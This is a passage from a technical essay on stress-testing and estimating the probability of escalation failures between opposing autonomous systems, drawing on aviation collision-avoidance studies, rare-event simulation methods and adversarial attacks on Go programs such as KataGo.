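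Recent work continues in this direction, mostly with road vehicles. *Dynasto* (2026) combines a learned adversary that acts during a run with an evolutionary search over the starting conditions, a division similar to the one in Guo's study. *MARL-OT* (2025) uses several learning agents to guide fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of varied inputs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, cites a 2025 tool called STCLocker that tests for deadlocks, in which each vehicle is stuck waiting for another to move. A deadlock is an interaction failure by the definition used here, since it disappears if one vehicle stops reacting and drives on. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies AST to ships, and the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) also lists uses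 in flight management and language models.

### What changes when the other side is an enemy

Enemies exchange no coordination messages, so each side must infer the other's next move from its own sensors. The search therefore needs to include sensor errors among the disturbances. The ACAS X experiments used noise-free sensors, so the search could not have found a failure that began with a false reading. The failure in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages cannot happen between enemies, but both sides can dodge in the same direction, a simpler failure that the messages prevent.

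The two sides also run different software, which is easy to set up because the simulator accepts any program with the right inputs and outputs. Lee and colleagues replaced ACAS X with the older TCAS without changing anything else, although both aircraft in an encounter always ran the same system.

Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbances in different steps are independent, given the current state. This is reasonable for gusts of wind but not for deception, because the steps of a feint are planned together. Suppose a feint consists of five false approaches, and the tester gives each a probability of 0.1. The search multiplies these and treats the feint as a 1 in 100,000 event. But once Red decides to feint, it will make all five approaches, so the right number is the probability of that decision, which might be 1 in 20. The tester should have the simulator draw Red's plan once, at the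 start of the run, and have Red's policy follow it.

A false turn signal led to one of the collisions that Corso and colleagues found. A car coming from the left switched on its turn signal but drove straight on, and the self-driving car relied on the signal and pulled out too early. In their simulator this was a random event with a probability of 0.001 per step, but a hostile driver could do it every time.

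The measure of distance from failure needs the most thought. For collisions, the closest approach works well because it shrinks steadily until the aircraft meet. It is a poor guide to escalation, since two patrols can pass close by without incident while two ships far apart exchange fire. The highest alert level reached is better but coarse. If Blue responds only when its threat score exceeds 0.6, runs with peak scores of 0.1 and 0.59 both stay at level 0, and the search ranks them equally even though the second almost set off a response. If Blue's software reveals its threat score, the tester can instead measure how far the peak score fell short of the threshold. Otherwise, the search has to cross the first threshold by chance.

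A measure based only on alert level also rewards the search for raising Blue's level when Red's actions played no part. To avoid this, the tester can count the longest chain in which each action responds to the other side's previous one. If failure means six such responses in a row, a run with four has a distance of 2, and a run in which Blue raises its own level five times because of a faulty sensor has a distance of at least 5.

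### Rewarding only the failures that need both sides

A more direct way to find interaction failures is to build the comparison into the search. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed a version of AST that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds. The simulators are identical except that the first contains the system under test and the second contains a baseline. The search receives the bonus R if the first simulator fails and −d₁ if it doesn't. It receives −R if the second fails and +d₂ if it doesn't. The reward also includes the logarithms of both simulators' step probabilities.

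They used it to look for encounters that ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters with 3,000 iterations each and kept the ten best paths from every search. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained such a failure, from only 10 encounters. One cause was that ACAS X warns later to spare pilots needless alerts. This delay can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Each search took three hours on one processor, twice as long as ordinary AST, so the study used 8,100 processor-hours.

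Lee and colleagues' longer article reports the reverse comparison, in which the search found 39 cases, from 22 encounters, where TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. One of these is the published result that most resembles an escalation loop. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its advice just as they crossed in altitude, so when the pilots responded, their manoeuvres brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots had reacted, so the new manoeuvres were wrong too. The aircraft nearly collided at the third crossing. Each response fitted a situation that had already passed, as in Richardson's equations with a delayed correction.

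The same design could compare a Red that reacts with a Red that does not. This is an untested adaptation of differential AST, not a published result. It would work as follows:

1. Run the engagement once without disturbances, with both sides reacting, and record what Red does.
2. Set up two simulators with Blue's live software in each. In the first, Red reacts. In the second, Red repeats the recording.
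3. Drive both with the same seeds, using a separate stream for each source of chance.
4. Reward a failure in the first simulator and penalise one in the second.

Take the earlier example in which each side goes one level above the other, on a scale from 0 to 5, with a bonus of 10. Leaving out the logarithms, three kinds of run would score like this:

| What happens to Blue's sensor | Highest level if Red reacts | Highest level if Red is frozen | Score |
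|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| One false reading | 5 | 2 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| False readings that keep rising | 5 | 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Ordinary AST would give the same bonus in the last two rows. The differential version favours the one in which Red's reactions matter.

Two parts of the published reward would need changing. The logarithms should count only for the simulator in which Red reacts, because the second simulator repeats the same disturbances and its recorded Red adds no randomness. The term +d₂ also needs a smaller weight. It favours runs in which Blue stays completely calm against the recorded Red, so an interaction failure in which Blue reaches level 4 by itself would score 11 instead of 13 for no good reason.

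This search freezes only Red, so the tester still has to run the full replay test, which also freezes Blue, on every result. A third simulator with Blue frozen could do that check during the search, but each iteration would take 50% longer.

### How a search can mislead

Once AST has found a failure, it is designed to spend the rest of the search looking for more likely paths to that failure, which tends to produce many versions of the same event. The ACAS X developers already knew that a near collision can follow if a pilot accelerates hard against the advice, so in the differential study Lee and colleagues penalised such paths to push the search elsewhere. A tester of weapons could do the same by describing each failure with a short signature, such as which side responded to what and in which order, and penalising signatures already recorded. The penalty has to be narrow. If it covers every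 run with a late radar report, it will also hide new failures that begin with such a report.

Some results are too unlikely to matter, and the reported probabilities aren't always enough to identify them. In one type of near collision, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived at another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues point out that such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive a traffic alert well before any advice to manoeuvre, and the simulator left this alert out. An expert therefore needs to check whether each result could be affected by something the simulator omits.

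Lee and colleagues report values of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the crossing during the pilot's delay and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for a failure with three aircraft. Because the disturbances are continuous, these are probability densities, not probabilities, and they depend on the units. If a tester measured one disturbance in feet per minute instead of feet per second, its density would fall by a factor of 60 in every step, and over 36 steps the value for the path would fall by a factor of about 10⁶⁴. This lowers the values of long paths more than those of short ones, so it can alter which of two failures looks more likely. Dividing disturbances into a few classes with ordinary probabilities, as Corso and colleagues did, avoids the problem. Koren's example of a car at a pedestrian crossing also avoids it, because it scores each disturbance by its distance from the average relative to the normal spread, which has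 no units.

Koren and colleagues argue that finding the most likely failure is useful because no other failure can be more probable. This is true of individual paths if the search has found the most likely one. But it doesn't limit the total probability of failure, since the probabilities of many less likely paths can add up, as they do on the alert ladder.

Treating an empty result as proof of safety would be the worst mistake. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. Koren and colleagues warn that AST can get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. A tester does not have such a model for Red. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that stress testing in general gives no guarantees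 because it does not cover every scenario.

A tester can at least check whether the search would have found a failure of known difficulty. For example, the tester can extend the alert ladder to level 10 and keep both sides' probability of raising at 0.2. The chance of sustained fire drops to 1 in 349,525, so 2,000 random runs would have only about a 0.6 percent chance of finding it. The correct answer is nine raises in a row, and if the search does not return that path, its settings need adjusting. The tester can then plant a fault in a copy of Blue's software, such as a rule that answers one rare kind of manoeuvre twice as strongly as it should, and ask a colleague who does not know about the fault to run the search. If the search misses the planted fault, then finding no failures in Blue's real software is weak evidence that it has no similar fault.

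## Estimating how often an escalation spiral would occur

Once AST has found a runaway sequence, Blue's owner knows that the simulated systems can escalate, but not how often they would. A failure that follows one in 300 false alarms requires a different response from one that follows one in 300 million. AST's success rate doesn't measure this frequency, because the search is designed to make failures common.

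Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding noise to its estimate of another vehicle's position. Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. When AST chose the noise, 94.6 percent of 300 runs ended in a collision. When a diffusion model trained to generate failures chose it, nine of 300 did. The truck's software and the assumed noise model were the same throughout. Only the random runs directly measure how often collisions occur under that noise model, and they imply a rate below about 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence.

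The probability of the most likely failure path underestimates the total probability of failure because it leaves out every other path. On the alert ladder with a raise probability of 0.2, the most likely path is the direct climb, which has a probability of 0.0016, about 55 percent of the total of 1 in 341. That share is unusually large because the ladder allows so few moves. In a simulator with dozens of steps and a continuous range of disturbances at each one, no single path has a meaningful share. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

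### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest estimate comes from running the simulator n times, with every disturbance as likely as the model says it is, and dividing the number of failures by n. If the true probability is P, the standard error as a fraction of P is

√((1 − P) / (nP)).

On the ladder, (1 − P)/P is 340, so estimating P with a relative standard error of 10 percent takes 340/0.01, or 34,000, runs. About 100 of those runs end in sustained fire. Estimating the probability of any rare failure this precisely takes about 100 failures, so the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to that probability.

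If a run takes one second, 34,000 runs take nine and a half hours. On the longer, ten-level ladder, where the chance of reaching the top is 1 in 349,525, the same precision requires 35 million runs, or more than 13 months. A tester who only wants an upper limit needs fewer runs, since about 3/P runs without a failure show at 95 percent confidence that the probability is below P. On the longer ladder, that is still about a million runs.

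### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks the climb into stages that are each fairly common, estimates the chance of completing each stage, and multiplies the results. On the ladder it works like this:

1. Start n runs at level 1 and stop each one when it reaches level 2 or falls to 0.
2. Save the full state of every run that reached level 2.
3. Start n new runs from states picked at random among those saved, with new random numbers, and stop each when it reaches level 3 or falls to 0.
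4. Continue in the same way to level 5, then multiply the four fractions of runs that succeeded.

The exact chances for the ladder are:

| Stage | Chance of succeeding before falling to 0 |
|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 0.200 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 0.238 |
| Level 3 to 4 | 0.247 |
| Level 4 to 5 | 0.249 |

Their product is 1/341. The chances increase slightly because a run that starts higher can drop a level or two and still recover.

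A stage with n runs, each with probability s of succeeding, adds (1 − s)/(ns) to the square of the relative error. The four stages together add 13.26/n, so about 1,330 runs per stage, or 5,300 in all, give the same 10 percent precision as 34,000 plain runs. The saving in computing time is smaller, because runs that start at higher levels take longer to fall back to 0. Overall, splitting simulates about a quarter as many decisions as plain runs do. The advantage is much larger on the ten-level ladder, where splitting needs about 25,400 runs instead of 35 million.

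If the simulator cannot save the state of Blue's software, the tester can recreate it by replaying the random seeds, as AST does, but the replay takes some of the computing time that the method would otherwise save.

The new random numbers must also be able to change what happens next. In the faulty-sensor example, both sides follow fixed rules after the false reading, so a thousand copies started from level 2 would all do the same thing. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a form of splitting that avoids this problem. It ranks complete runs by how close they came to failure, keeps the closest fraction, makes small random changes to the disturbances in those runs, and repeats the process until the runs fail.

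### When the levels mislead

The alert level works well on the ladder because nothing else about a run affects what happens next. In a realistic simulator, two runs at the same alert level can have very different chances of ending in sustained fire. Suppose 1 percent of the runs that reach level 2 have a delayed stand-down order, which gives them a 50 percent chance of ending in sustained fire, while the rest have almost no chance. If 200 runs reach level 2, about two of them will have the delay. But in roughly one repetition out of seven, no run will have it, and the estimate will be close to zero. Making more copies doesn't help, because they all come from the same 200 runs.

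*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) shows that the estimator's variance includes a separate term that disappears only if every state at a given level has the same chance of going on to failure. The ideal level measure is therefore the chance of failure itself, which the tester is trying to estimate.

Escalation can also take more than one route. Splitting requires each run to cross the thresholds in order, as *Approximating committor functions* (2026) explains for simulations of molecules. Suppose Blue's software can also jump straight from level 1 to level 5 when it detects a particular kind of radar signal, and that this has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The jump would account for about a quarter of all escalations, but it would occur only about once in the 1,330 runs of the opening stage. Splitting reduces the number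 of runs needed to study the gradual climb, but it doesn't make the jump occur more often.

An older form of splitting makes a fixed number of copies whenever a run reaches a new level. If that number is poorly chosen, the number of runs can grow or shrink sharply. With ten copies at each level of the ten-level ladder, the last stage would begin with more than 1,000 runs for every one that started at the bottom. With two copies, it would begin with one run for every 340 that started. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, consider runaway growth in the number of runs more troubling than the method's other weakness, high variance. Lagnoux and Lezaud advise making all stages equally hard and matching the number of copies to the difficulty, so a stage that one run in four completes needs four copies. Fixing the number of runs per stage, as in the steps above, also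 keeps the total under control.

A tester can check for these problems by repeating the whole procedure perhaps 20 times and seeing how much the estimates vary. Repeating it with a different measure, such as the longest chain of responses between the two sides, also helps. If the two measures give clearly different probabilities, at least one of the estimates leaves out a route to escalation.

### Importance sampling

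Importance sampling makes the disturbances that lead to failure more common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. If a sequence of disturbances x has true probability p(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), each run gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

The estimate is the sum of the weights of all failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. If the tester made a sequence ten times more common than it really is, a run with that sequence has a weight of one tenth.

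Suppose the tester makes each side on the ladder raise the level with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2. Each raise multiplies the run's weight by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and each drop multiplies it by 4. Every run from level 1 to level 5 has four more raises than drops, so its weight is 1/256. About 75 percent of runs now reach sustained fire, so the estimated probability under the original settings is 0.75/256, or about 1/341. Because the runs that reach sustained fire all have the same weight, 34 runs are enough for 10 percent precision.

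| Method | Runs needed, five levels | Runs needed, ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 34,000 | 35 million |
| Multilevel splitting | 5,300 | 25,400 |
| Importance sampling, raising with probability 0.8 | 34 | 34 |

Most real problems are harder than this because the tester can alter only the disturbances, and it is rarely obvious which way to change them.

The method can also give a badly wrong estimate if the tester makes both sides raise every time. Every run is then the direct climb, with a weight of 0.0016, so the estimate is exactly 0.0016 however often the tester repeats it. This is 45 percent too low because runs that drop on the way up never occur.

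Raising the level with probability 0.99 allows those runs to occur, but so rarely that their weights become very large. An escalating run has a weight of 0.0017 if the level never drops, 0.027 if it drops once, 0.44 if it drops twice and 7.0 if it drops three times. In just under half of experiments with 1,000 runs, no escalating run has more than one drop. Those experiments underestimate the probability by about 19 percent on average, but their calculated standard error is only about 6 percent. About one experiment in 50 includes an escalating run with three drops, which alone adds 0.007 to the estimate, more than twice the true probability.

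If runs can go on indefinitely, the variance is infinite for any raise probability above about 0.93. Dean and Dupuis warn that importance sampling can be much worse than plain simulation in this way, and that the instability may not appear until the tester has generated a huge amount of data. Splitting limits this problem because its weights can't exceed one.

A common check is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It estimates how many equally weighted runs would be as informative as the sample. In the experiments that come out 19 percent low, it would be about 240 out of 1,000, which seems adequate. The check can miss the error because it uses only the weights of runs already sampled.

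### Using AST's failures to guide the sampling

The best possible q would produce only failures, in their true proportions, which is what the sampling for the left-turning car aimed at. The tester can't build it exactly without already knowing the answer, but AST finds the point where it is highest. Lipkis and Agogino use this as a starting point. In each step their method draws an ordinary disturbance with probability ε, and otherwise draws one centred on the disturbance that AST chose. For a disturbance x and AST's choice x*, where the ordinary disturbances average zero, the weight for that step is

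p(x) / [εp(x) + (1 − ε)p(x − x*)],

and the weight of the run is the product over all its steps.

The variance of the estimate depends heavily on ε. On the ladder, AST always chooses to raise. Setting ε to 0.25 makes both sides raise with probability 0.8, the value that needed only 34 runs. Setting it to 0.05 makes that probability 0.96, where the variance is infinite. The ordinary draws keep the weight in any one step below 1/ε, but the weights multiply across steps, so the total can still become very large. With ε at 0.05, each step can multiply the weight by almost 20, and ten steps by up to about ten trillion.

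If AST has found several different failures, the tester should choose one at the start of each run and follow it throughout. Lipkis and Agogino give the example of two failures that lie in opposite directions, where switching between them at every step would average them out and produce neither. The same would happen if one runaway sequence needed an early reaction from Red and another needed a late one.

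They tried the method on a small simulated aircraft that drifts in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far from the runway's centre line. The aircraft doesn't steer, so they could calculate the exact probability of failure, 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need more than a trillion runs to produce one failure. They trained a neural network for 25,000 runs to produce failures, sampled another ten million runs around its outputs, and got 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19 percent too low. The standard error was 42 percent of the estimate, so the estimate is less than three standard errors above zero. Finding the right order of magnitude for something this rare is impressive, but the problem was very simple, and they expect worse results for failures that take more steps to develop.

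The errors also tend to make the system look safer than it is. Lipkis and Agogino found that a partly trained search consistently underestimated how often failures occur, because it had not learned where all of them were. They suggest also running plain simulation, which gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on the search, even if it finds no failures. In later work, they avoid the unstable weights by drawing failures with a Markov chain, which moves from one failing run to another by small random changes.

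### Learning where to sample

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration of how much harder it is to estimate the probability of failure than to find a failure. The DeepMind team trained agents to drive a simulated racing car and keep a simulated humanoid standing. The finished agents rarely failed, so the team trained a network on failures from earlier in training to predict which starting conditions were likely to lead to failure.

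| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, car | 5 | 1,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, humanoid | 33 | 110,000 |
| Runs to estimate the probability, car | 750 | 11,000 |
| Runs to estimate the probability, humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 |

The number of runs needed to find a failure is the median over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value with 95 percent confidence. For the humanoid, the guided estimate took about 450 times as many runs as the guided search. The estimate takes more runs because it has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the overall failure rate, while a search can stop at the first failure.

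A tester could train a similar predictor on older versions of Blue's software. The predictor would help only if those versions failed in ways related to the current version's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge for their own agents. If an older version escalated because of its own bugs, whatever Red did, the predictor would direct the sampling towards the wrong runs.

Most newer work tries to cover the range of possible failures better. The established approach is the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of disturbances, keeps the most dangerous ones, fits a new sampling distribution to them and repeats. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes it as a systematic way to steer simulated encounters towards near collisions. But in one scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it drew too few failures from two regions and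 too many from a third, where failures were rare. Diffusion models can represent more complicated sets of failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), they matched the true distribution of failures better than the alternatives on five test problems. Warner and colleagues found that diffusion models also produced more varied and more likely failures in the truck simulation than AST, which kept returning to a single pattern. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the error estimate instead, providing confidence limits that hold for a finite number of samples.

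*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent check of rare-event estimates against known answers, using language models. Its method alters a model's weights so that the model produces a chosen rare output more often, then corrects for the change with importance sampling. The method was tested on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a hundred million, but not to show that a small change to Blue's software has made it safer.

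Splitting seems the better method to start with for escalation, because alert levels provide natural stages and a poor choice of stages does limited damage. Importance sampling guided by AST is more useful when the danger comes from one rare disturbance that splitting would have to wait for. Running both takes little computation compared with plain simulation. If their estimates differ by more than their margins of error allow, one method has probably missed a group of failures. The tester should try both on the alert ladder first, where the right answer is known.

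### What the number means

The ladder's estimate of 1 in 341 applies only after a false alarm, and only if each side raises with probability 0.2. It doesn't include the chance of a false alarm or the chance that the two forces meet. The standard error measures only random sampling variation. If the real Red raises with probability 0.3, the true figure is nearly three times as high, and running more simulations with Red's probability set to 0.2 will not reveal this.

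The estimate also depends on the disturbance model. Warner and colleagues set the truck's sensor noise at the most that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring its real sensors, and argue that any sensor within the specification should do as well or better. This is reasonable for a truck following another vehicle, but when two opposing systems both act on thresholds, less noise isn't necessarily safer. Similarly, in Dewar's combat model, adding one soldier could make a side lose a battle.

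A yearly figure needs two more numbers:

expected escalations per year = encounters per year × triggers per encounter × chance of escalation after a trigger.

Suppose, for illustration, that Blue and Red meet 2,000 times a year and that one encounter in 100 produces a false alarm. The 20 false alarms, each with a 1 in 341 chance of escalating, give 0.059 expected escalations a year, or about one every 17 years. If only one encounter in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the same simulation result gives about one escalation every 1,700 years.

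Averages can hide most of the risk. Suppose ten of the 20 false alarms happen during a crisis, when both sides are quicker to respond, and each of those has a one in 20 chance of leading to sustained fire. The crisis alarms then add 0.5 expected escalations a year, while the other ten add 0.03. The tester therefore has to calculate the product separately for each kind of encounter and trigger, then add the results.

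Civil aviation can take many of these inputs from its radar recordings, but no such recordings exist for flash wars. Blue's owner may know how often its own sensors raise false alarms, but outsiders generally don't, and nobody outside Red's forces knows how Red's software would respond. Anyone who publishes a yearly risk of flash war therefore has to assume most of the inputs. Unless they state the number of encounters, the trigger rates and their assumptions about Red, the figure is a personal judgement that readers cannot check.

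An owner that doesn't know the trigger rate can work backward from the escalation rate it would accept. If it would accept one escalation in 1,000 years, and each false alarm has a 1 in 341 chance of causing one, it can tolerate about one false alarm every three years. The owner can compare that limit with its maintenance and exercise records, though the limit depends on what was assumed about Red.

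## Testing how far the findings depend on the assumed opponent

The alert ladder shows how much of an escalation estimate can come from the assumed opponent. Suppose Blue's software stays the same and raises the level with probability pB = 0.2 at each of its decisions. The tester varies only pR, the probability that Red raises it, and solves the ladder again for each value.

| pR | Chance of sustained fire after the false alarm |
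|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,666 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 341 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 26 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 1 | certain |

The chance rises by a factor of 476 from the first row to the fourth. The last row is for the Red described earlier, which always raises the level. Its result holds for any pB above zero, because even a very cautious Blue eventually raises the level at levels 2 and 4.

The chance of sustained fire also depends on whether Red makes a new decision each turn. Suppose Red instead decides once, at the start of the run, with a 0.2 probability of raising the level at every turn and a 0.8 probability of lowering it at every turn. This Red responds to a first false alarm with a raise 20 percent of the time, as does the Red in the second row, so an analyst who has seen only first responses cannot tell them apart. But its chance of sustained fire is 1 in 5, compared with 1 in 341 for the Red in the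 second row.

### Replaying, searching again and comparing

Real simulators have no formula to solve again, so the tester has to run them against a set of Reds, built in the ways described earlier. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replay each sequence that the search found, with the same disturbances, against every other Red policy in the set.
2. Repeat the whole search against each of these policies, with the same number of runs.
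3. Estimate the probability of failure for every pairing of a Blue version with a Red policy, and enter it in a cross-play table.
4. Compare the failures by their signatures (which side responded to what, and in which order), and report which ones persist against other Reds, which vanish and which are new.

The first step, replaying 100 sequences against ten Reds, takes 1,000 runs, or about 17 minutes at one second each. Searching 100 starting situations against ten Reds, with 2,000 runs per search, takes two million runs, or about 23 days on one machine. This difference may lead analysts to stop after the replays.

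Replays alone understate the danger because the search fitted each sequence to the Red it was running against. In the earlier example of a Red that doubles any move larger than 2, a Blue move of size 3 is enough to start an endless exchange. Suppose the search finds a sensor fault that causes Blue to make that move, and the tester replays it against a second Red that ignores moves up to size 5. The second Red does nothing, so the tester records that the failure has vanished. A new search would find a slightly worse fault that causes Blue to make a move of size 6, which the second Red answers with a move of size 12.

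The findings can also depend on the assumed opponent's timing. A late message may cause a failure only because Red reacts after two seconds. If Red reacted after three, the same delay might be harmless and a longer one harmful. Replaying each sequence with small shifts in timing and size catches some of these cases, but only a new search can find a failure that works differently.

### The attacks on KataGo

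Experiments with the game of Go have measured the gap between replaying an old attack and searching for a new one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. KataGo corresponds to Blue, and the trained opponents to Red. The opponents could query KataGo's neural network on any position, but they couldn't see or alter its weights.

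The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without look-ahead search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, at which point a tester who relied on replaying old attacks would have stopped testing.

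A new attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, lured it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7 percent, even when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. Amateurs can beat this attacker, so it doesn't win by playing Go well.

Two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, shared KataGo's weakness, but the fixed attacker was poor at exploiting it in them. Without further training, it won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those win rates alone would have wrongly suggested that the weakness was mostly KataGo's own. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, learned the strategy and beat Leela Zero with it by hand, and other people later used it against ELF OpenGo.

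Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The percentages are the attackers' win rates, at differing amounts of search by the defended program:

| Defence | Earlier attacks | Newly trained or retuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the ring attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | low single digits | 81% |
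| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

In the first case, retuning the old attacker took only 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence. Another attacker beat the same defended program in 91 percent of games with an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defended version, which gave a full cross-play table. Each attacker could usually beat the version it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Each defended version could usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, provided it used some search. The final version beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth won 42 percent of games against it even when it used 65,536 steps of search per move. A table with only the first eight attackers would have wrongly suggested that the program had overcome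 its weakness.

The table was also misleading about three of the intermediate versions, which seemed to resist their own attackers well. Tseng and colleagues think those attackers had got stuck in training, because the final attacker beat all three versions. A low failure rate in a cross-play table can therefore mean either that Blue is good or that the trained Red is bad. Training each Red several times with different random seeds helps to distinguish the two.

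The defences were partly effective. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against the second defence at 512 steps of search won only 4 percent at 4,096 steps. Go also differs from an armed standoff in important ways. In Go, one side has to lose, and losing a game isn't the same as escalating. In a standoff, an enemy probably can't run Blue's software as often as it likes to find a weakness.

Ordinary opponents may also rarely find such a weakness by accident. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. This is mildly reassuring if Red isn't looking for Blue's faults. But it means years of uneventful patrols would provide little evidence about how Blue responds to a Red that behaves strangely because of a bug.

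Training a separate attacker for every version takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Policies* and its successor both used hundreds or thousands of days of graphics-processor time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation. It needs no training and searches for game situations in which a given policy does badly. A tester could use something similar to choose starting situations for each Red before running the full search.

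### When an agent fits its partner too closely

KataGo failed against opponents trained to beat it, but agents can also fail with partners that mean them no harm. Lanctot and colleagues used their partner-swapping experiment to define a measure of this called joint policy correlation. If D is the average score of the pairs that trained together and O is the average score of the mixed pairs, the loss is

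(D − O)/D.

On the smallest laser tag map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, which gives the 34 percent loss reported earlier.

Training against a set of policies reduced the loss, but enlarging the set soon made little difference. On the largest map, the loss was still 25 percent for agents trained with three levels of policies, 16 percent with five, and 15 percent with ten. The extra policies came from the same training method, so they may have added little that was new. A tester who adds twenty more Reds of the same kind can expect a similarly small gain.

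The measure is easy to adapt to failures. Suppose each of three Blue versions fails once in 1,000 runs against the Red its own developers used, and once in 200 runs against the Reds the other two teams used. Failures are five times as common with unfamiliar opponents, so the first figure is a poor estimate of how often Blue would fail against the real Red. With only one Blue version, the tester can compare its failure rate against the Reds its developers used with its failure rate against Reds they never saw.

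*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an extreme case from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A policy trained by playing with itself scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with one trained to expose its weaknesses. The paper's method for training such partners is designed to avoid ones that simply sabotage the task, since almost any policy would do badly with those.

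### Pilots in simulated air encounters

Civil aviation has the most detailed evidence on how a safety result changes with the parties' behaviour. In a Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre study, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, Stroeve (2023) compared TCAS II, the current version of TCAS, with a development version of ACAS Xa. The study used an agent-based simulation, which models each sensor, pilot and avoidance system separately and simulates how they interact.

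One set held 50,000 encounters in which aircraft both turned and changed their vertical speed, and all of them would have ended in a near collision if nobody had intervened. Stroeve simulated each encounter 20 times with different random errors. The table gives the remaining near collisions per 10,000 runs:

| How the pilots respond to advice | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both always respond, with standard delays | 39 | 34 |
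| Both always respond, with varying delay and strength | 46 | 49 |
| Each ignores the first advice one time in ten, but may follow later advice | 76 | 95 |
| Each ignores the first advice one time in ten, and then sticks to that decision | 195 | 211 |
| One responds as standard, the other never does | 333 | 398 |

The pilots' behaviour mattered far more than the choice of system. The two systems never differ by more than about a quarter, while the value in the last row is 8.5 times the value in the first for TCAS II and 11.6 times for ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa did better than TCAS II with standard pilots but worse with every other kind, so a comparison that assumed standard pilots would have favoured it only because of that assumption. In encounters where aircraft changed only their vertical speed, though, ACAS Xa did better in every case. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer,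 partly because the encounters don't represent real air traffic.

The pilots in the third and fourth rows ignore the first advice equally often, so they resemble the two Reds that raised the alert level equally often at first. However, pilots who stick to their first decision cause more than twice as many near collisions as pilots who reconsider.

Nobody is sure which row is closest to reality, even though pilots train for these situations and radar records what they do. Stroeve cites a US analysis of 80,955 encounters in which pilots followed an initial instruction to climb or descend 62 percent of the time. A European study of 1,176 advisories found that pilots did not follow the initial advisory, or did the opposite, in 10 percent of cases. The two studies measured different things, but the gap between their results is large for such a well-documented group. The uncertainty about an adversary's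 secret software must be much larger.

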